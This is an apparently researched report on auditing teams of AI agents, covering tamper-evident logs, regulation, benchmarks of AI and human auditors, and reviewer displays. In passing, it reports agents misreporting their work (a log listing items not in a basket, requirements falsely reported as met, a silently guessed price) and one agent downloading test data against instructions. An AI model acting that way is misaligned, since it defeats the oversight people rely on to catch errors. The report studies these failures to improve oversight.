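Solozobov rated four kinds of decision system on six types of evidence, such as the reasons for a decision and the order of events. Systems with fixed rules produce five of the six automatically, while teams of AI agents produce none. These ratings are Solozobov's judgements about typical designs, not measurements. Developers can recover some of the evidence by adding logging, but by Solozobov's ratings this would give only a partial record of the context and the timing.

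The problem is worse when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose a supplier's agent had sent the invoices to the lender's agent. The lender's log would show that 600 arrived, but only the supplier's log could show whether 600 or 1,000 had been sent. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an entry for delegated work records the agent that requested it, the limits of its authority and the hash of the matching entry in that agent's log. An auditor with access to both logs can then trace the request from one company to the other.

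If two companies don't trust each other's logs, published hashes let an outsider check whether either has changed its entries. Companies that already agree on an auditor or a timestamping service may be able to do this more cheaply without a blockchain. Either way, they need a separate agreement about who stores the entries and who may read them, because a hash does not reveal the text behind it. The recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key, so a company could show an auditor three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest private.

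### What official guidance asks for

The Australian government commissioned the Gradient Institute to write *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, published in August 2026. The report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings by who can set rules for the agents. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The less control an organisation has over the other agents, the more its safety depends on agreements and infrastructure it does not own.

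For logging, this means a company can require all its own agents to write to one log, but needs a contract to see a supplier's log and may have no way to obtain a stranger's. Reid and colleagues also point to a lack of standards for identifying agents, so a company may receive a validly signed message and still not know whose agent sent it. Their report is a guide to choosing controls and does not impose duties or recommend policies.

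The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology emphasises documentation but, as Salas notes, does not prescribe a design like MATRIX.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it does not require hash chains or similar protection against tampering. The Act does not treat every agent as high-risk, and Brömme notes that a company's duties also depend on its role and on transitional rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, so companies need to check which date now applies.

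## Whether traceable records help AI auditors find errors

Even a complete, unaltered log is useful only if someone finds the errors in it. AI models can read such logs much faster than people, and researchers have tested them on two tasks: finding the step that caused a known failure, and noticing what is wrong with work that looks successful. Only the second task involves hidden breaks, but some tests of the first compare different records of the same run, which makes the effect of the record easier to see.

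### Finding the faulty step in a failed run

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Its labels give the earliest step whose error caused the wrong final answer. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked five commercial models to find that step in runs averaging 9 steps and in longer ones averaging 29:

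| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Random guessing would find the right step about 11% of the time in a 9-step run and 3% in a 29-step run. The models did far better, but they still chose the wrong step in more than 60% of the long runs. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, so the gap between the two Opus models on long runs would be a single run. Both companies now have stronger models.

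Smaller models may detect more errors than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The classifier picked the step containing the error in 37–48% of short runs, while the best prompt for each model did so in 11–24%. But the classifier was trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not, so the gap doesn't prove that the models had already detected the errors.

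Some of the apparent errors are disagreements about blame. According to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), careful annotators can reasonably blame different steps because they make different assumptions about how the agents should have proceeded. The rules for assigning blame differ too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a reviewer that misses an error it was supposed to catch, because the run could still have recovered until then. If the invoice team had included an agent to compare record counts, that agent would be to blame under this rule instead of the retrieval agent.

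### What the auditor can see

The Who&When dataset stores what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that these omissions make it impossible to reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21% of the dataset's cases. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including the inputs, tool logs and configuration. An auditor that could search the full record identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of runs, compared with 17% without the inputs and configuration. Letting the auditor rerun the system from a suspected step raised the share to 33%.

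These auditors also knew the correct answer to the original task, which a real auditor often doesn't. When they weren't given that answer, the 30% score fell to 26%. The test used models from 2025, so the effect of the missing inputs is more informative than the scores.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) varied more precisely what the auditing models could see of each run. A program generated 216 faulty runs in which agents had to update a designated record, such as an order, but a component chose a valid reference to a different one. Nothing looked wrong until several steps later, when the update succeeded on the wrong record and a final check reported the mismatch. Five models then tried to find where the fault began, using different views of the same runs.

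With the full record, the models identified the step where the failure began in 34–97% of cases. With any of three reduced views, they still detected nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. One of these views included only fields with direct counterparts in the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry. The result doesn't necessarily apply to every OpenTelemetry log, since developers can add their own fields.

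Removing only the content of the agents' decisions reduced every model's score to zero. This is partly due to the test's design, in which each faulty run has a twin where the same fault enters at another step. Without the decisions, the twins look identical. An auditor that gives the same answer to both can be right about only one, so the highest possible score was about 50%. Removing the provenance, which here linked each reference to the record it stood for, also lowered scores substantially, by an amount that depended on the model.

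When two runs with different origins look identical, an auditor should answer that the evidence is inconclusive. Two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when told to check whether the evidence was sufficient. For the other three, this instruction reduced such answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points. An auditor with an incomplete record can therefore confidently blame the wrong agent.

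One generator produced all these faults, and a check at the end of each run reported the failure. The invoice report had no such check, so the near-perfect detection rate does not apply to it.

### Auditing work that looks successful

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published in October 2026, introduces a benchmark without that announcement. In it, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) test whether auditors can find decisions that a user would want to check. Their AgentMonBench has three parts, each with 100 examples from software engineering:

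- **SpecGAP:** The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents that specify 100 programs. The auditor compares each document with the code and lists important behaviour that the document no longer specifies.
- **SilentSwap:** Each program contains five changes that contradict its document but pass all its existing tests. One example replaces an exact match with a looser measure of similarity, which changes the meaning of a score.
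- **FeedbackTrace:** These are real sessions with coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something. The auditor has to name the decision that called for the user's confirmation and cite the evidence.

None of the parts tests handoffs between agents, and only FeedbackTrace contains a log of an agent's work. SilentSwap still resembles the invoice case, because every routine check passes.

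Eight models served as auditors. Each worked once with the raw material and once with an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), which a program builds by fixed rules, without a language model:

1. The program cuts the material into evidence units, such as a line of code, a paragraph of an agent's message, or a tool call with its result. Each unit keeps its original text and location.
2. It groups the units into behaviours. In code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result. In a session, it consists of a user's demand, the agent's action and the agent's response.
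3. It groups related behaviours into scopes, such as one function or one task in a session.
4. It draws edges between scopes, for example where one function calls another or a task refers to an earlier one.

For a program, the software then ranks the files by their relevance to the document. The auditor chooses files, and the software shows it the functions that the document mentions, their direct neighbours and the matching passages. For a session, the auditor receives the history arranged by task. Unlike the provenance graphs described earlier, EBG has no edges for support or contradiction, so the auditor has to judge these itself.

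### Finding the place and understanding the change

SilentSwap scores these two abilities separately. The localization score (LS) compares the lines that the auditor names with the lines that changed:

overlap = 2 × shared lines / (lines named + lines changed)

The overlap counts as zero unless the auditor also names the right file and function. LS is the average overlap across the five changes. If lines 10–19 changed and the auditor names lines 15–24, the overlap is 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. If the auditor locates the other four changes exactly, LS is 4.5 / 5 = 0.9.

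Change correctness (CC) measures whether the auditor correctly describes both the old and the new behaviour. Two AI judges score it independently. A program earns 1 if all five descriptions are right, 0.5 if four are right, and 0 otherwise.

These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. RepoGraph, the other method in the comparison, is an existing way of retrieving code through a graph of definitions and calls:

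| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Raw material | RepoGraph | EBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identifies the missing requirements | 0.456 | 0.410 | 0.505 |
| SpecGAP: locates the relevant code | 0.501 | 0.445 | 0.569 |
| SilentSwap: locates the changes (LS) | 0.464 | 0.459 | 0.671 |
| SilentSwap: describes the changes (CC) | 0.598 | 0.463 | 0.598 |
| FeedbackTrace: identifies the decision | 0.480 | – | 0.493 |
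| FeedbackTrace: cites a correct piece of evidence | 0.550 | – | 0.610 |

All eight models located evidence better with EBG in all three parts. On SilentSwap, the average gain was 0.15 for LS but only 0.03 for CC. A graph doesn't always help, since Sol did worse with RepoGraph than with the raw material on every measure tested.

Sol's CC score was unchanged with the graph because one judge's score rose from 0.590 to 0.605 and the other's fell by the same amount. The scale is also coarse, so an auditor that went from one correct description to three would score 0 both times. Sol may therefore have understood somewhat more with the graph, but it did not explain all or nearly all of the changes in noticeably more programs.

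In the main tests, the instructions also said that there was something to find, and that each SilentSwap program had exactly five changes. Sun and colleagues ran a separate test with three auditors, in which half the examples had nothing to report. EBG raised the detection rate in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight. On the real sessions, GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of those with a problem and 36% of those without when it read the raw log. With EBG, it flagged 54% and 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, still flagged 84% of the sessions without a problem.

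### Evidence in view, error missed

Sun and colleagues checked whether the same three auditors had been shown the necessary evidence when they failed with EBG. They had been shown it in 74–81% of the SpecGAP failures and in 69–79% of the cases where they did not correctly locate a SilentSwap change, depending on the auditor and the judge. In the remaining cases, the auditor had not opened the right file, or the graph's view of that file had left out the relevant lines.

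For FeedbackTrace, the share was 100%, which is less surprising because the auditor receives the session's history all at once. These shares count only failures. For instance, GLM-5.3 failed to locate 111 of the 500 changes by one judge's count, and it had the evidence in view for 77 of those 111.

So most of these failures would have remained even if the software had retrieved every relevant line. Arranging the lines differently might still have prevented some of them, since displaying a line does not make its importance obvious. Asking a specific question can also help. Sun and colleagues built EBG into the coding agent Codex, along with checklists and prompts to review the work. In one task, Codex without these additions reported that a check of an outside service had passed. With them, it noticed that the check had only reused a stored response, and reported that nobody had tested the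 live connection. They ran each of five such tasks once with all the additions and once with none, so the results can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the checklists and prompts.

### The DiscoveryAgent audit

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auditors can check research claims against records from different systems. The DiscoveryAgent system is a team of agents that analyses scientific data in rounds. It saves a checkpoint after every query, keeps a running summary of its findings and stores each version of its code. The two other systems were Kosmos, an automated research system that left 50 separate packages of notebooks and transcripts, and a general coding agent that left one large folder of logs, code and results.

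All three systems had worked on the same astronomy task, classifying stars by how their brightness varies. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and had Claude models falsify 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or deleting a caveat. They repeated this five times with different selections. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

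As the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's claims. F1 penalises both missed errors and false accusations, so catching 24 of the 25 false claims with one false accusation would give 0.96. Sol scored lower on the other two systems' claims, and the smaller GPT-5.6 models scored lower still on those.

The auditor needed the record to perform well, because a false number seldom looks false in a report. With only the report, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67, so the auditor evidently missed most of the false claims.

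The auditors also missed errors when the correct information was in the record:

| Change to the report | Where the correct information was | Auditors that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | In a file that the summary only pointed to | 3 of 6 |
| Confusion between two rare classes lowered from 43% to 34% | In a notebook's output, not in the main results table | 5 of 9 |
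| Scores for rare classes inflated | In summaries that mixed results from several model versions | 7 of 9 |
| Warning about reusing validation data removed | Scattered across separate experiments | 0 of 3 |

The first two cases come from Kosmos and the others from the coding agent. An auditor had to connect several experiments to notice the missing warning, but could have found either Kosmos error from a single number.

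Audits also found faults that nobody had planted. In one case, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. The checkpoints showed the round in which this happened, so the team restored an earlier state and reran the work with stricter controls. In one round of a genetics project, an audit found that the agent had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, which undermined the round's conclusion.

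### What the comparisons isolate

The experiments differ in how much changes along with the record:

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Pu | The run and its fault | The fields that the auditor could see |
| Chen and colleagues, reduced records | The run and its label | Whether the record included inputs and configuration |
| Sun and colleagues, main test | The example, the auditor and the scoring | The arrangement, the ranking of files and the text that the auditor read |
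| Sun and colleagues, EBG with parts removed | The auditor and the underlying evidence units | The grouping, the edges or the guidance on what to read |
| Queen and colleagues | The auditor and the number of false claims | The system, the claims, the particular errors, the record and the amount of text |

Removing parts of EBG gives the strongest evidence that arrangement itself matters. On SilentSwap, presenting the same behaviours as a flat list, without scopes or edges, lowered LS by 0.11–0.14 for the three auditors tested. Splitting the behaviours into single evidence units lowered it by 0.05–0.09. Removing the file ranking and the matching document passages lowered it more than either change, by 0.15–0.21, so directing the auditor to the right material was at least as important as arranging that material well.

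In FeedbackTrace, which involves no choice of files, the flat list reduced the number of sessions with a correct citation by only 3 to 10 out of 100. The effect seems real but modest, at least for logs of this length. But the raw material became harder to use as it grew. Across the three auditors, the average share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% for the shortest third of the logs to 42% for the longest third. EBG raised the share for the longest third by 11 percentage points.

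The DiscoveryAgent result is larger, but its cause is less clear. Some systems' false claims may have been easier to catch, so Queen and colleagues had AI graders rate the difficulty of each one without knowing which system it came from. Auditors still caught more of DiscoveryAgent's false claims at comparable levels of difficulty. But its record also contains running summaries, which the other systems may have lacked, so the advantage could come from extra content as well as better organisation. A cleaner test would rearrange the files from a single Kosmos run into checkpoints, add no new text, and repeat the audit with the same false claims.

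Both teams also tested their own methods. Sun and colleagues ran six of their eight auditors with reasoning turned off and the other two on a low setting. An auditor that reasons more might need less help from a graph, or might make better use of one. Structure can also draw an auditor's attention away from some errors. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method had the best step accuracy of those it compared on Who&When. But on some of the longer runs, that method and another structured one identified the right agent less often, possibly because they overlook failures that their structures do not represent.

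### When the auditor shares a model or a record with the author

An AI auditor may share the blind spots of the model whose work it checks. Queen and colleagues reduced this risk by using GPT-5.6 as the auditor, since the audited system ran mainly on Claude and Claude models had written the false claims. They did not test a Claude auditor for comparison, so the size of the risk remains unknown.

AgentMonBench has a related problem in its scoring, because one of the judges, GLM-5.2, also scored its successor, GLM-5.3. On a separate measure of whether the auditor had found the right code, GLM-5.2 scored GLM-5.3 slightly lower with EBG (0.620) than with the raw material (0.645). The other judge, Qwen3.7-Max, scored the same answers much higher with EBG (0.590) than with the raw material (0.375). This does not establish favouritism, since GLM-5.2 also gave two of the GPT models much higher scores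 than Qwen did. The LS results avoid the problem because a program calculates them from line numbers.

Using a different model does not help if the author's mistake is already in the record, as it was in the invoice case. The DiscoveryAgent test did not cover this problem, because the researchers falsified the reports after the work ended and the running summaries still held the original results.

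## Whether people catch more errors when they can inspect the work

AI auditors usually did better with a fuller or better-arranged record, but they still missed errors that were visible in it. Human reviewers also miss such errors, and they have much less time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user who wanted to retrace the answer would have had to read a 7,230-word log.

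An inspectable record could help a reviewer find more errors, work faster, better judge how confident to be, or make better final decisions. These benefits don't always occur together. A reviewer can notice an error and still accept the work, or become more confident without finding anything new.

### What reviewers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who used agents at least weekly. Twelve of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards. They found it slow to review code they had not written, and whenever the agent corrected something, they had to look through the code again in case it had changed something else.

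Many therefore relied on shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they knew little about.

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, although two agents can easily share a source or a mistake. Others were stricter, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. The interviews do not show how many errors these habits missed. But in the invoice case, the first two shortcuts would have missed the error, because the plan would have included "retrieve all 1,000 invoices" and a test of the division would have passed.

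Scientists also rely on the agent's description of its work. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (September 2026) recorded how biologists checked an agent's analyses. They consulted the agent's written account on 50 occasions, its code on 31, and a built-in AI reviewer on 18. On 32 occasions they could not tell what the agent had done, which default settings it had used or what state the analysis was in. The researchers did not judge whether the analyses were correct, so the counts cannot show which source was most useful.

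### Missing errors with the full trace available

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent operates a web browser. It displays the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots, which the researchers together call a trace.

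In the first study, each person supervised three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Working together, the person and the agent got a pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and the savings from an aquarium pass wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

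The trace could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket in the browser held only two.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people do when they check an agent's work. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the required checks, and in two it passed them despite a defect. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the required checks covered only basic functions.

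Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They had seldom been idle in the other 43:

| What happened in the tasks where the defect remained | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a sensible but different risk | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
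| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent wrote a program to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Asking the agent to "check the code" would not necessarily reveal this, nor would a test with a cancelled charge, although cancellations were also part of the task. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the total should be zero.

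When AI auditors missed an error, they had usually been shown the evidence they needed to catch it. Here, in 34 of the 43 failures, the participant had never run a test that could expose the defect, although a careful reader could have found it in the code. Agents also often fail to act on contrary evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found such evidence in 72% of 95 failed runs, and in 88% of the runs that contained it, no agent acted on it.

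Participants were almost as confident when they had not fixed the defect as when they had. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect or failed to fix it. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they did not. They then saw their results, but their confidence was hardly better calibrated in the second round, when the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

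Time spent was more closely related to the outcome. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This does not prove that slower reviewing finds more errors, because repairing a defect also takes time. Participants also rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they succeeded, though finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

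The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants made extra checks on just over 91% of tasks in both rounds, but more of the checks in the second round could expose the defect. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement. Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

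The 39% depends on which defects the researchers planted, since success on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Everyone also used the same interface, so the experiment shows where people failed but does not test a remedy.

### Redesigning the trace

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. Another was a text whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. The third, a specification, listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with the assumptions that the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum memberships would bring no guests. Participants judged finished answers, two thirds of them wrong:

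| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different questions, so differences in the questions' difficulty may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows little except the process, so it can look sensible even when the agent carried out a step badly.

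For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full trace, with highlighted passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. The paper gives accuracy as percentages, but its averages imply these exact counts:

| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
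| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display did not help people find more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody rejected a right answer with the new display, which happened twice with the ordinary trace. People who found an error did so 41 seconds sooner, but with so few participants this could be chance. The clearest change was that people who accepted a wrong answer were more certain of it, though the 95% interval for this effect only just excludes zero (standardised effect 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

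Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks in the display may have contributed to participants' false confidence. The researchers marked the requirements by hand and followed the agent's account even when it was false, so participants saw a green tick when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. The researchers also note that participants could use the web freely and that many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

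### Drawing the work as a diagram

A diagram gave better results in Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*. Their program, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a diagram with a box for each step and lines that show how data passed between steps. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or run that step again. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks. In some sessions they had only a chat window with the prompt, a progress list and the results, and in others they also had the diagram. They judged correctly whether the agent had completed the task in 30% of sessions without the diagram and 65% with it:

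| Task | Error | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sorting news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Cataloguing books | The prompt left out saving non-fiction to a third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Adding customer reviews | The agent read the old reviews but did not filter them out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
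| All | | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

In the book task, the omission appeared as a missing branch. One participant noticed that two branches updated the first and second sheets and that there should have been a third branch. The swapped articles were also easy to see, because the lines led to the wrong places. The error with the customer reviews was harder to see. The diagram contained the step that read the old reviews, but most participants overlooked that this step had no effect on what the agent added.

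Every task contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The diagram may have made people more suspicious as well as better informed, and the experiment can't show how often it would lead them to reject good work. Suspicion alone would probably have helped about equally with every error, so the very uneven gains suggest that it wasn't the only cause, but each figure is based on only five or six sessions.

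How participants used the evidence also mattered:

| How the participant reviewed the work | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both, without comparing them | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources with one another | 17 of 23 |

Some participants compared sources, either by reading the prompt against the output or by rerunning a step and checking its result against the final one. They were right in 6 of 10 sessions without the diagram and 11 of 13 with it. Participants chose their own methods, so careful people may have both compared more and judged better. Still, those who looked only at outputs often checked whether something was there but not whether it was right. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed that the screening had worked.

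The diagram also improved understanding. Participants recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with it and 78% without it, and they correctly answered 82% of questions about the process, compared with 57%. They also rated their own understanding higher, at 4.47 out of 5 compared with 3.88. These higher ratings had some basis in better understanding, whereas participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues became more confident without finding more errors.

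*From Watching to Steering* (2026) also found a clear benefit from a visual display, VibeTrace. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded sessions with coding agents, and got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the coding program's ordinary logs. But the questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. A manager reading a finished report has no such question to guide the search, so the result is better evidence that the display helps people find an explanation than that it helps them notice something is wrong.

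### Citations that people trust without opening

Citations are the most familiar way to make a text inspectable. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how they affect trust. Participants received a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. Participants reported significantly more trust in answers with citations, even random ones.

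People who checked the citations trusted the answers significantly less. Participants chose whether to check, so what they found may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The researchers measured trust, not whether people accepted false answers, so the experiment does not establish how many bad decisions a random citation would cause.

These results make the citation audits more worrying, because a reader who never opens a report's links may still trust the report more for having them, even when the links don't support its claims. Similarly, some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said they accepted a wrong answer because of the evidence displayed for each requirement.

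Even a reader who opens every citation sees only the sources the agent chose. One participant in the same study complained that citations led people along the agent's path and gave them no way to check against other sources. Another could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

### Four outcomes that move separately

The experiments measured different things, so a benefit in one column of this table does not imply a benefit in the next:

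| Study | Errors found | Time | Confidence | Final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | No change | Slightly shorter, perhaps by chance | Higher, especially in wrong acceptances | Little change |
| Wu and colleagues | More, but every task had an error | Not reported for reviewing | Not measured | More correct judgements, with no test of false alarms |
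| *From Watching to Steering* | More correct answers to set questions | Shorter | Not reported | Not tested |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No comparison of displays | Longer when participants fixed the defect | Nearly the same whether or not they fixed it | 39% of silent defects fixed |
| Ding and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Trust rose even with random citations | Not measured |

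People who notice an error may still decide to accept the result. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one person noticed that the agent had returned five of six recipes and decided that five were enough. That was reasonable for recipes, but a manager who knowingly accepted an incomplete list of the invoices would have made a serious mistake. None of these experiments gave wrong decisions realistic consequences, so they can't show how people would weigh a doubt against a deadline or the loss of a customer.

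### Which breaks a display can reveal

Passi and Singh observed a correct result hiding a faulty method in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the result was within the permitted range and would have passed a check of the output. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the number.

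The same scientists used a simple plot to check another analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines showing their positions should move in opposite directions. If they don't, something is wrong with the data. But the plot still looks normal if an agent attaches every label to the wrong video frame. This mistake is common when agents move data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

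What a reviewer can see therefore depends on the kind of break:

| Break | What can reveal it | What can leave it hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never carried out a step | A diagram with a missing branch | An output that looks complete |
| The agent guessed a missing price | A list of assumptions | A long trace that mentions the guess once |
| The agent used one fly for the whole group | The code or the results for each fly | A final figure within the permitted range |
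| The agent misjudged a fact in a document | The document and knowledge of the subject | A diagram in which every step is present |
| The agent reported a requirement as met when it was not | A direct look at the website or file | A checklist based on the agent's report |
| The database never returned some records | An independent count | Any display of only what the agents received |

A diagram of the invoice case would show an unbroken line from the database to the report, so the manager would have to open the first box and understand the truncation flag to find the gap. A specification would work better if it showed "1,000 invoices requested, 600 received" beside the 2%, because the manager could see the gap without already suspecting a problem. But if a program had ticked "all invoices retrieved" based on the retrieval agent's note, the display would have made the error more convincing.

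### Evidence from real organisations

None of the controlled experiments had people review a multi-agent workflow as part of an organisation's real work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited employees of a real firm but gave them set questions about shopping, prices and travel. Wu and colleagues based their tasks on real office workflows but replayed recorded runs in an invented workplace. Dissanayake and colleagues used one coding agent and short exercises.

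The studies of real work have the opposite limitation. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed people who mostly gave agents small tasks in their own jobs, and did not count the errors those people missed. Passi and Singh observed a working laboratory, but its scientists were still evaluating agents and did not yet rely on them. In the X-ray experiments and the calligraphy business, teams of agents did real work and people caught errors, but nobody compared different ways of displaying the record.

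People might catch more or fewer errors in ordinary work than in an experiment. Participants in an experiment know that their task is to look for errors, and several who tested the redesigned trace said they would make less effort in everyday use, especially when little was at stake. But one of the programmers said that the exercises felt unimportant and that they would check more on a serious task. A manager who knows the customer might also find a 2% overdue rate surprisingly low, a clue that an outsider recruited for an experiment wouldn't have.

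Reviewers at work also need permission to act on what they find. Passi and Singh argue that organisations often make someone responsible for an agent without giving them the time, expertise or authority to stop it. They recommend deciding in advance who may halt a process, inspect its records, demand a rerun or refuse a result. A manager who sees that 400 invoices are missing can prevent the error only if the company lets the credit decision wait.
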